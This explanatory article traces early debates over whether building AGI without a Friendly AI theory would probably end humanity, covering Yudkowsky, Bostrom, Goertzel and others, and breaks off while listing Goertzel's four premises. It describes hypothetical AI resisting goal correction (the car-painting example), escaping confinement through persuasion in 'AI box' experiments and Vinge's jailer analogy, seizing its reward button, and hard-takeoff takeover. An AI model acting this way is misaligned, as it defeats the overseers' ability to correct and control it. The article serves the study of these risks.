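# The claim that building advanced AI without a safety theory would be catastrophic: early arguments and their reception

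## The people, the institute and the basic terms

During the 2000s, a small group of writers around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit, argued that anyone who built an advanced AI without a worked-out theory of how to make it safe would probably end the human race. Ben Goertzel, a former Director of Research at the institute, was trying to build an advanced AI. Commenters on his blog told him they hoped his project would fail so that he would not kill everybody, and in October 2010 he replied at length in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He wrote that the institute's community believed humanity would very likely die out if he succeeded. He agreed that advanced AI might kill everyone but not that it probably would, and he had found no clear argument for the stronger claim in the institute's writings.

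### The terms

Both sides were talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do intellectual work across domains as a human can. An AGI could learn chess, then bookkeeping, then organic chemistry, without anyone rebuilding it for each. No such system existed in 2010. Researchers used the term "narrow AI" for the specialised programs that did exist, such as chess programs that could only play chess.

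A Friendly AI (the institute capitalized "Friendly") is an AI whose designers have given it goals that benefit humanity and continue to do so as the system changes itself. For example, an AGI that looks for cures, and still aims to help patients after rewriting half its own code, would be Friendly. The term also refers to the theory of how to build such an AI.

An unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals leave out what humans value. The word "unfriendly" is a bit misleading because it suggests malice, which was never the worry. The institute's introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), criticizes films for giving machines human hostility and speeches of self-justification. It argues that human hostility is a product of evolution and will not appear in source code unless somebody puts it there. The same is true of human kindness, so a machine that nobody has taught to care about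 people would have no reason to spare them, even if it had no grudge against them.

The article illustrates this with a factory AI whose one absolute goal is to paint cars green. When the managers decide they want red cars and try to change the goal, the AI predicts that its future self would paint cars red, leaving fewer green cars. That outcome is bad by its current goal, so it resists the change, without any feeling about the managers. According to the article, an early, childlike AI would not get far by resisting, but a much more capable one might. The article suggests making the goal probabilistic. An AI that treats "green" as its best guess at what the programmers want can take the word "red" as new information about what they want, and correct itself.

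An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin of humanity's future. The term covers an asteroid strike large enough to kill everyone, but not a lesser catastrophe such as an earthquake that destroys a city. Goertzel listed AGI among such risks, along with nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI.

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Suppose a program finds a faster way to learn and installs it. The improved program then finds a further improvement that the old one would have missed, and so on. The Singularity Institute said in an undated circular that this process would start when machines surpass humans at designing AI, and that it could quickly lead to an "intelligence explosion".

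A hard takeoff, also called "FOOM" in these circles, is a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability too fast for people to intervene. Engineers might go home on Friday with a system about as clever as they are and come back on Monday to find that they can no longer switch it off. Self-improvement would not necessarily lead to a hard takeoff. If each improvement were harder to find than the one before, the rise could take decades, and people would have time to notice a flaw in the system's goals and fix it.

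### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI with no formal education after high school, was twenty when he founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. They incorporated it on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Futurists used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which machines smarter than people take over shaping events, and events can no longer be predicted.

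The institute's founders set out to build advanced AI, not to warn others against it. They wrote in their tax filing that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, now describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger between 2000 and 2003, but the 2007 mission statement still included "developing" a safe, self-modifying AGI. By 2010, as Goertzel remarked, the institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work.

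Donors funded the Singularity Institute's work, and the sums were modest. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a drive in the winter of 2005–06 that matched gifts up to $100,000. Five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced another drive, matching up to $115,000. The institute had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, which put it closer to people who could give such sums.

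The institute's main public event was the Singularity Summit, a conference it held every year from 2006, when the first took place at Stanford University, to 2012. The speakers included people who disagreed with the institute. At the 2009 Summit in New York, The New Atlantis (2009) reported, Goertzel spoke on routes to beneficial AGI through virtual pets, robot children and artificial bioscientists. His 2006 talk was titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and he told the 2009 audience that he now had seven left, though the original estimate had assumed that people really tried. He hoped to build AGI within the decade, which was what many of the institute's followers most feared, and he credited the institute for being open enough to give him a platform.

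In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation founded by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to give up its name because people kept confusing the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI (2013) explained that the new name also suited a turn towards technical research. Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". MIRI has since become more pessimistic. It now calls human extinction the default outcome and wants AI development to stop until someone works out how to give AI systems the right goals.

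### Where the argument ran, and who took part

The early argument took place mostly on mailing lists and blogs, and very little of it appeared in academic journals. Someone might post a half-finished claim and get fifty replies by the next day. This is one reason it is hard to say exactly what "the institute" believed in a given year.

The SL4 list opened in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how startling an idea about the future is to a newcomer, and its members treated superintelligent AI as an ordinary topic. In his "AI box" experiments, Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and tried, through conversation alone, to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the institute, played the gatekeeper in August 2005 and let the AI out. The AGI list, which Goertzel ran, drew more of the people who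 were designing systems. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, came from that group. He had worked at Goertzel's company Webmind, and in 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an early critic with a rival proposal to train AIs to value human happiness.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. He shared Yudkowsky's interest in machine intelligence but doubted that it would arrive in a sudden leap. The two wrote on the blog for more than two years, Yudkowsky almost daily, and at the end of 2008 they debated hard takeoff there at length.

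Yudkowsky then founded LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, in February 2009, and brought his readers there. It became the main place where people discussed the institute's ideas. The institute also recruited from it. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, many of the institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it through LessWrong. Agreement on LessWrong is therefore weak evidence that an argument would persuade outsiders, though disagreement there is probably stronger evidence that it wouldn't.

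Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, popularised the term "existential risk". From 2005 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the only sizeable research group on such questions besides the Singularity Institute, which he also advised. Luke Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in April 2011 and was running it by November. Holden Karnofsky, an outsider, had co-founded GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, and he looked at the Singularity Institute as he would at any other organisation asking for money.

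### Goertzel's ties to the institute

Goertzel had known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s, and when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. In his 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in New York in 2000 and tried to persuade the company to stop building AGI, or at least to think very hard about safety. Goertzel was writing twenty-five years later, and his recollection doesn't fit neatly with MIRI's account, in which the institute set out that same year to speed AI up. Perhaps Yudkowsky was pursuing both aims. Goertzel also remembers him showing off Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky wanted to use for building AI.

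The formal connection came through OpenCog, an open-source platform for building AGI that grew out of software from Goertzel's company Novamente. In 2008 the institute and Novamente jointly provided the seed money. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* lists both as founding sponsors and records that from January 2008 the institute paid for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt. It gives the long-term goal as "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", with tools for safety as part of the work. Nobody claimed to have proved that OpenCog would be safe, so it was an odd project to fund for anyone who believed that AGI without a prior proof of safety would probably kill everyone. Either the institute's managers did not hold that belief in 2008, or they did not yet base their funding decisions on it.

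Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at about the same time. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates this to September 2007, while Goertzel connects it with the OpenCog funding. He used the title in public, and UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile on a Maryland university research group's site, lists it next to his role in organising the first conference on AGI. But Goertzel says he never directed any of the institute's research apart from OpenCog. Someone at the institute later played the connection down further, pointing out that he had drawn no salary and that the funding had been the idea of Tyler Emerson, then the executive director. Emerson left early in 2009 and Michael Vassar took over the leadership. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title.

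Goertzel stayed on as an adviser, and said in the 2010 essay that this was "going great". MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) still introduces him as one of the institute's advisers. Both sides knew each other's work well. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything that Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and the institute had paid for some of Goertzel's code. Both also had a stake in the claim, since Goertzel ought to stop work if it was right, and the institute would lose much of its case for putting theory before building if it was wrong.

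### The main texts, 2001–2012

- May 2001: Kurzweil's website publishes *What is Friendly AI?*, the short introduction to the institute's theory.
- June 2001: Yudkowsky releases version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, the book-length treatment.
- 2002: Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks*, a paper that defines the category and places badly designed superintelligence in it. Hibbard publishes his book *Super-Intelligent Machines*.
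- May 2004: Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.
- 2008: The Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, includes Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He had written it at least two years earlier.
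- November–December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate hard takeoff on Overcoming Bias.
- January 2009: Yudkowsky posts *Value is Fragile*, on how much a future could lose if its makers left out one part of human values.
- April 2009: Yudkowsky completes the Sequences, his long run of blog essays on rationality and AI.
- 29 October 2010: Goertzel posts his essay on the "Scary Idea".
- August 2011: Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* appears at the fourth AGI conference, part of the series that Goertzel helped to start.
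- 2012: Goertzel publishes *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*
- 11 May 2012: Karnofsky posts *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his critique of the institute, on LessWrong.
- 10 July 2012: Muehlhauser replies for the institute.

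## Early positions on unfriendly AI, up to 2008

Several scientists warned about machines with the wrong goals decades before the Singularity Institute existed, but none of them concluded that people should hold off building advanced AI until they had a theory of how to make it safe. Yudkowsky, by his own account, reached that conclusion late in 2002, about two years after he founded the institute with the aim of building AI.

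### Warnings before the institute

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the view that a machine can never get out of hand because it only produces what people have put into it. He gave the counterexample of checkers programs, the best of which adjusted their own strategy by reviewing past games. After ten to twenty hours of play, they could beat the people who had written them.

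Wiener worried that a fast machine might finish its task before anyone understood what it was doing, and that its goal might differ from the one its owners had in mind. His argument requires the machine to be faster than its owners, but not cleverer. If the program running a bottle factory maximizes output, the factory may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also expected armies to train learning machines on war games, since nobody can fight enough real wars for the purpose. If the scoring rules don't match the country's interests, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. When people can't interrupt a machine, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

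In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

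Meeting Good's proviso is the whole problem of Friendly AI, and he didn't say how to do it. He had written in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. But he opened the 1965 paper by stating that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. As a Gizmodo article points out, people who quote the paper nearly always leave out both that opening sentence and the proviso. MIRI works almost entirely on Friendly AI, but even its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before the proviso.

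Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, complained that Good had described the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought such a machine would not be a tool of humans, any more than humans are tools of rabbits. He also thought nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation gives someone an economic or military advantage, and a law against the next advance would only ensure that somebody else made it first.

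Vinge did not trust confinement, which the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed. He compared a confined AI to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" for the jailers that happened to lead to escape. Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He listed human extinction as one possible result and gave no odds. He recommended more work on tools that make people smarter, alongside AI research, in the hope of a better starting point.

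Other writers expected machines to displace people but didn't object, or didn't object strongly enough to oppose building them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines in *Mind Children* (1988) as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the future as children do. Someone who sees machines as rightful heirs has no strong reason to consider it a failure when they replace us. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who tried to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a war over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions of people, but he still leaned towards building them.

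### *Creating Friendly AI* (2001)

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky was an enthusiast too, and wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He describes his outlook at the time in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a blog post about his mistakes. He had grown up treasuring technological progress above his own life. He accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he believed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would come and would be too smart to go wrong.

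By 2001 Yudkowsky had noticed that somebody would have to design the AI's goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated this as an engineering problem to solve while building the AI. About half of the book's roughly 280 pages deal with the design of the goal system. The book already contains many premises of the later argument, including that AI might quickly improve far past the human level, that a safeguard which works only while the AI is stupid or believes something false will fail in the long run, and that designers should assume they can't restrain the AI by force.

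In this design, the AI has a top-level goal, Friendliness, and pursues everything else only as a means to it. Suppose a medical AI keeps a refrigerator cold because the vaccines in it will help patients. Once someone has used the last vaccine, the AI should stop trying to keep the refrigerator cold. Yudkowsky called a system with this property "cleanly causal". The property is meant to stop a means from becoming an end. One failure he wanted to rule out was the "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the goal it was supposed to serve. An AI would make roughly this mistake if it killed its makers while turning the solar system into computer hardware to solve a mathematics problem.

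He uses an imaginary planet to explain why the means should stay open. On this planet, whether to drive on the right or the left is a violent political issue. The Dexters want everyone on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left, but both parties ultimately want fewer deaths on the road. They disagree about which side is safer, which anyone could test. A Dexter programmer who wrote "drive on the right" into a traffic AI would be building in a belief that might be false, whereas an AI whose goal was fewer deaths could find out which side was safer.

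The top-level goal might also be wrong, and the book's most ambitious proposal addresses this problem. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its description of Friendliness as a best guess and the programmers' corrections as evidence, like the car-painting AI that can learn from the word "red".

This AI could still be only as good as its programmers' last correction, so Yudkowsky wanted it to work out why they had said what they said. If they forbid it to deceive patients because they care about consent, it can learn to value consent too, and then notice cases in which the programmers themselves have ignored it. He called such underlying principles "shapers". The AI should also examine how it came to have its goals. If a line in its goal system is there because a programmer mistyped a word, the AI should recognize that a typing error doesn't justify a goal, and repair the line. An ideal AI would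 do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and if a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, it would redesign itself to follow that book.

The 2001 design reduces how much the programmers must get right at the start, but they still have to write the part that corrects their mistakes, and write it correctly. Yudkowsky made this point himself five years later, using an old programmers' joke about a "Do-What-I-Mean" instruction that would make a computer carry out the intention behind bad code. If someone defined "what I mean" as whatever leaves the programmers most satisfied with the code, a superintelligence running on that definition might rewrite their brains until they were perfectly satisfied.

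The book did not require anyone to stop building AI. Its contents list puts a minus sign next to regulation and relinquishment (agreeing not to build the technology), and a plus sign next to selective support for the better projects. Goertzel's warm endorsement, printed at the front, was therefore of a programme he could follow while he went on building, whereas the one he rejected in 2010 required him to wait.

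### What changed in 2002

In late 2002, Yudkowsky reviewed the AI proposals he had written in 1997 and worked out what they would have done, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that the risk he had wanted to take would have killed him and everyone else. He had no code and had never been close to running any, but he refused to take comfort from that because he had fully intended to write it.

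Yudkowsky is harder on his 2001 self, who had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI and still did not say "Stop". Part of the reason was that a researcher who admitted he wasn't ready to write code lost standing at once, since the field had no recognised place for someone who meant to build AGI but was still trying to find out how. He thinks the larger reason was that he didn't believe "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me". He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car crashes happen and doesn't bother with a seat belt. He had written careful arguments for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, but had never pictured the mistake happening.

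His factual beliefs had not changed much. In 2001 he already thought that an AI might quickly become unstoppable and that everything depended on its goals. He moved from "include safety in the design" to "do not build until you know how" because he changed his mind about what a builder may do without knowing whether a design is safe. Before 2002 he felt free to go on unless he could show that a design would fail, but afterwards he would go on only if he could show that it would succeed. In the post he states the new rule as "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

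Two premises support the rule. The first is that acceptable outcomes are a very small target in a very large space, so a design nobody understands will almost certainly miss. When Yudkowsky told other AGI builders this, they would answer that he couldn't know their plan wouldn't work, which sounded to him like "How can you be so sure I won't win the lottery?" If this premise were false, an untested design might have fair odds of success. The second is that a miss kills everyone, so nobody would be left to learn that the design was bad and fix it.

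The post relies heavily on the lottery comparison but does little to justify it. A lottery player knows nothing about the winning number, while an engineer who understands part of a system knows something useful. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much this helps, or how much understanding would be enough. He also passes quickly over the argument that if a careful builder waits, a careless one may go ahead. He admits that he used to make this argument himself, and suspects that people who make it find the thought of losing a race more vivid than the thought of six billion deaths. That may well be true of them, but it doesn't answer the argument, which Shane Legg raised again in the comments.

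Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, in a post meant to teach a lesson, so he may have made the realisation seem more sudden than it was. The broad outline still holds. The plus and minus signs of 2001 fit his memory of himself as someone who would not say "stop". A commenter also found a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, if someone would pay at least $100 million a year for it. He added that humanity wasn't giving such projects enough attention to support them, and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He had evidently considered other routes to greater intelligence but stayed with AI, though he gave up his plan to start coding before he understood the problem.

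### The position of 2006

Yudkowsky made the public case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. His list message of June 2006 shows that he was already defending a draft on the SL4, AGI and transhumanist lists, where Hibbard objected to the draft's criticism of his proposal. The chapter was published in the Oxford volume in 2008.

Yudkowsky (2006) begins by saying that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He thinks the field has a history of grand, broken promises because people find it unusually easy to feel that they understand AI when they don't. Most observers blame the difficulty of AI, but he points out that making a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, and astronomers have no reputation for promising stars and failing to deliver. He argues that few people would press a button that they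 knew would destroy the world, but many might press it if they were confident that it did something else.

He blames a good part of this false confidence on anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that aren't human. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about God. The participants firmly stated that God could be in many places at once, but then retold the stories as if God were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake less strongly. People who picture a humanlike mind even after agreeing that it isn't one will tend to assume humanlike kindness as well.

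Yudkowsky considers it impossible to predict what AIs in general will do, but he doesn't think that rules out predictions about a particular design. An engineer can design a bridge and show that it will hold a thirty-ton truck, even though nobody can say whether an arbitrary structure would. He similarly defines Friendly AI as the knowledge needed to pick out one design for a mind and have good grounds for saying that its effects will be beneficial. He fears that researchers will instead work like alchemists, accumulating algorithms that happen to work without understanding the combination, and trusting that the result will be friendly. He writes that not knowing how to build a Friendly AI isn't deadly in itself if you know that you don't know.

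He is also more careful than many of his later readers about what follows from an AI's power. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the AI would also have to want to bake them. He calls this leap from ability to action the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. His examples include the arguments that we should not build AI because it could wipe out humanity, and that we should build it because it could save millions of lives. Both arguments need a further premise about the AI's goals.

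A builder's good intentions don't supply that premise either. The chapter distinguishes technical failure, in which the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which the code works as intended but the programmers wanted the wrong thing. Yudkowsky says the first communists sincerely expected workers' lives to improve. If they had programmed communism into an AI, they would have fixed a means in place and left the AI no way to drop it when the results turned out to be bad. The example of the Dexters and the Sinisters has the same lesson.

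Yudkowsky argues that work on Friendliness has to come first because AI might get much more capable in one jump. He considers sharp jumps likely, though he declines to give precise odds, and he says a plan for Friendly AI must survive one. Such a plan can't count on programmers watching the AI, rewriting it against its will or controlling a "reward button", since a smarter AI could take the button away. The only protection he calls indispensable is that the AI doesn't want to hurt anyone. If the first AI to make such a jump settles everyone's future, somebody has to get Friendliness right on the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

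Eliezer Yudkowsky considered faster computers a net loss, because they let people build AI with less understanding and do nothing to make it Friendly. He proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He also doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to a finished system. Users of neural networks had no idea how the networks reached a decision, and programs that had evolved by trial and error might do something extra that nobody had asked for. Researchers who spent decades perfecting such methods might have to start over to get a Friendly AI. He allowed that Friendly AI might be beyond human ability, but thought it more likely that the problem was solvable and that nobody would get around to solving it in time.

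He still did not ask governments to halt AI research. Stopping a technology everywhere needs nearly everyone to agree, and the raw materials for AI were already in people's wristwatches and dishwashers. He also wouldn't argue for limits on the use of supercomputers, which he expected the whole field to fight. He saw no more promise in waiting for smarter humans to solve the problem. He thought building AI would be easier than upgrading a brain, just as building a 747 is easier than scaling up a bird to that size. The remaining option was for a small group to work out the theory before others built the machine. The rule "do not build until you know how" therefore restrained only people who accepted the argument.

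Part of the chapter reappeared as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) in a scholarly collection, with a reply by the philosopher Colin Allen. Allen agreed that designers can choose the wrong target or misjudge how a system will behave in new conditions, but found the advice about as practical as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high. He also thought Yudkowsky had a false picture of engineering, because engineers refine inherited designs through repeated testing, with no guarantee of the best result. He complained that Yudkowsky "flashes forward" to a superhuman AI without explaining how it was developed. Allen thought the route mattered because an AI that grew out of self-driving cars might carry quite different risks from one that grew out of military robots.

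## How a claim of probable catastrophe differs from a warning

Colin Allen agreed that designers can give a machine the wrong target, but he did not conclude that the first powerful AI would probably kill everyone. Goertzel took a similar position in 2010, and before defending it he tried to state precisely the claim he was rejecting.

Goertzel first stated the claim roughly, writing that if he "or anybody else actively trying to build advanced AGI succeeds", then "we're highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". He soon gave a fuller version, that "progressing toward advanced AGI without a design for 'provably non-dangerous AGI'", or for something closely analogous such as Friendly AI, "is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

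Unlike the rough version, the fuller one exempts a project that starts from a provably safe design. Nobody had such a design in 2010, so the two versions had the same implication for a builder like Goertzel. The word "involuntary" also excludes a future in which people choose to turn into something else. Goertzel hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself and wanted everyone else to have the option.

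He admitted that his wording was approximate, since different people put the idea in different ways. His own wording also varied in strength, from "highly likely" to "almost sure to kill us all" further down the essay. A commenter on his blog had gone further, telling him that going ahead without being "100% sure that it's safe" was committing the Holocaust. The commenter did not say how likely disaster was, so someone who thought an AGI had a 99% chance of turning out well could still agree with the claim.

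### Five claims that people ran together

Goertzel, his commenters and the institute's supporters were arguing about at least five claims:

1. Advanced AGI could end the human race.
2. The chance of this is large enough to affect what people should do now.
3. If people build advanced AGI without a prior theory of Friendliness, it will probably end the human race.
4. Such a theory is the only protection, or the best one available.
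5. Nobody should build AGI yet.

The third claim is the strong claim, which Goertzel called the Scary Idea. Someone who accepts only the first two is making the cautionary claim, which is a warning.

People can accept that a disaster is possible and still ignore it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists the possibility that a particle accelerator sets off a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light, but adds that the best current physics seems to rule it out. Few people would change their plans because of that possibility. People also act on risks they think are improbable. Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing, even though it would almost certainly land.

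Someone can believe that AGI will probably go wrong without believing that theory is the remedy. One commenter in the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's essay suggested building a few dozen AGIs with no guarantee of friendliness, keeping them confined and not much cleverer than the brightest humans, and having them design a Friendly AI. People would check the proof before building anything from it.

Shane Legg accepted much of the danger but rejected the remedy of finishing a safety theory first. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he would rather somebody set off "a machine that will only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. For careless builders, at least, that is close to the strong claim. But Legg expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he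 wanted to make that first AGI as safe as possible. He thought a group that insisted on finishing the theory would probably be too late to affect the outcome.

Someone can also consider theory the best protection without wanting everyone else to stop building AI. One LessWrong reader guessed that Friendliness would be easier than AGI, and so thought the Scary Idea had no policy implications beyond "someone should work on FAI" (Friendly AI). Vladimir Nesov, who generally took Yudkowsky's side, told Legg that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of success counts as a design for Friendly AI, if a poor one. He said he would use it if doom were otherwise 99.9% certain.

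A person also doesn't have to accept these claims in order. Someone who thinks the stakes are high enough can conclude from a 2% risk that nobody should build AGI yet, without accepting that catastrophe is probable.

### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky had actually claimed

Goertzel wrote that most of the knowledgeable futurists who had close contact with the institute's views did not accept the Scary Idea, and he named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether Goertzel was right about Bostrom, and the discussion turned to a 2003 paper in which Bostrom warns against superintelligence without friendly goals. One commenter replied that this missed the point, since Goertzel urged caution too. The commenter wanted to know whether Bostrom thought projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race if they went ahead without a theory of Friendliness, and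 whether he considered developing the theory first the only way, or the most promising one, to avoid an extremely high risk.

Bostrom doesn't claim in either of his early papers that building advanced AI without a safety theory would probably be catastrophic. In the 2002 paper, he ranks possible "bangs", sudden disasters that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth, in rough order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody shuts down. He offers the order as a basis for discussion and doesn't give a probability for any single entry.

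He thinks it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. That figure covers disasters of every kind, including nuclear war and engineered viruses, so it isn't his estimate for AI alone. It also doesn't assume that AI is built without a safety theory.

Bostrom sets a low bar for calling something a risk. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk because, given what people knew at the time, there was some chance that it would. By that standard, Goertzel's agreement with Bostrom that AGI was a potential existential risk meant little more than that nobody could yet rule out the disaster.

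Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sounds much more like the institute. He imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He thinks the first superintelligence might well have no rival, so humanity's whole future could depend on its top goal, which he argues should be friendliness. He then asks whether people should speed up or slow down, and concludes that the overall risk is lowest if they build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

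His reasoning depends on the order in which technologies arrive. A superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but the reverse isn't true. If nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence 20%, humanity faces a 20% risk when superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger. The risk rises to 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) when nanotechnology comes first, because humanity then has to survive both.

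The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years let someone develop a theory that cut its risk from 20% to below about 11%, waiting would be safer. Someone who held the strong claim, and put the danger at 90% without a theory, would care far more about getting the theory than about which technology came first. Bostrom treats the order of the two technologies as very important, which suggests that he did not hold the strong claim in 2003. Judging by these papers, Goertzel seems to have been right about him.

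Yudkowsky came much closer to claiming that catastrophe was probable. Near the end of his 2008 debate with Hanson, he posted *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions without arguments. It states that the "default case of FOOM is an unFriendly AI" (Yudkowsky, 2008). In this default case, he expects researchers with shallow insights to build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. Each change makes it more capable, but some changes may also shift its values. Eventually it can modify itself without further drift, and whatever values it has by then stay fixed forever. In the case he hopes for, the builders understand the AI so well that it could go through a billion modifications in a row and keep its original values.

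None of these statements includes a numerical probability. In the 2010 LessWrong thread, one commenter called "the default case" "weasel wording". He suspected that the institute wanted people to believe the end was near unless they supported its work, but did not want to commit to a probability that critics could attack. Another commenter thought the meaning was plain. On this reading, the default case is what will most probably happen unless somebody takes specific steps to prevent it. The commenter's example was that if you knock down a beehive, the default case is that you get stung, which you can avoid by putting on a bee-keeping suit first.

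Defenders of the phrase then argued that untested code nearly always has bugs, so a self-improving AI would probably have some in the part meant to keep people alive. Somebody objected that companies test an operating system before they ship it, and asked why AGI builders wouldn't do the same. The defenders replied that nobody knew how to test whether an AI was Friendly.

The beehive reading is the natural one, and on it Yudkowsky did hold the strong claim, at least for any AI that undergoes a hard takeoff. The complaint still has some merit, because "most probably" could mean 55% or 99%, and a reader of the list can't tell which. A default also describes what happens when nobody takes precautions. It is a forecast only if builders won't take them or if the precautions they take won't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether that was so.

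*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, from January 2012, opens with a list of points on which Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed, including that humans are on a risky course in general. Goertzel even considered it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. One reader wondered how he could accept this and still not see why his project alarmed anyone. But Goertzel had agreed only that the disaster could happen. He had called the ethics of AGI a "Very Important Problem" in 2010, and he was willing to consider a pause later if experiments with early systems gave reason for one. He denied that the disaster was probable, that theory alone was the best protection, and that he should stop work in the meantime.

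### Goertzel's four premises and the arithmetic

Since he had not found a clear argument for the strong claim, Goertzel put one together from what he had read and heard. It has four premises:

- A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, and will probably drift quickly towards having little or no respect for human values.
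- Once AGI reaches a certain level, hard takeoffs are fairly likely, and people have little hope of stopping them.
- A hard takeoff from anything but a provably Friendly design is highly likely to lead to an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

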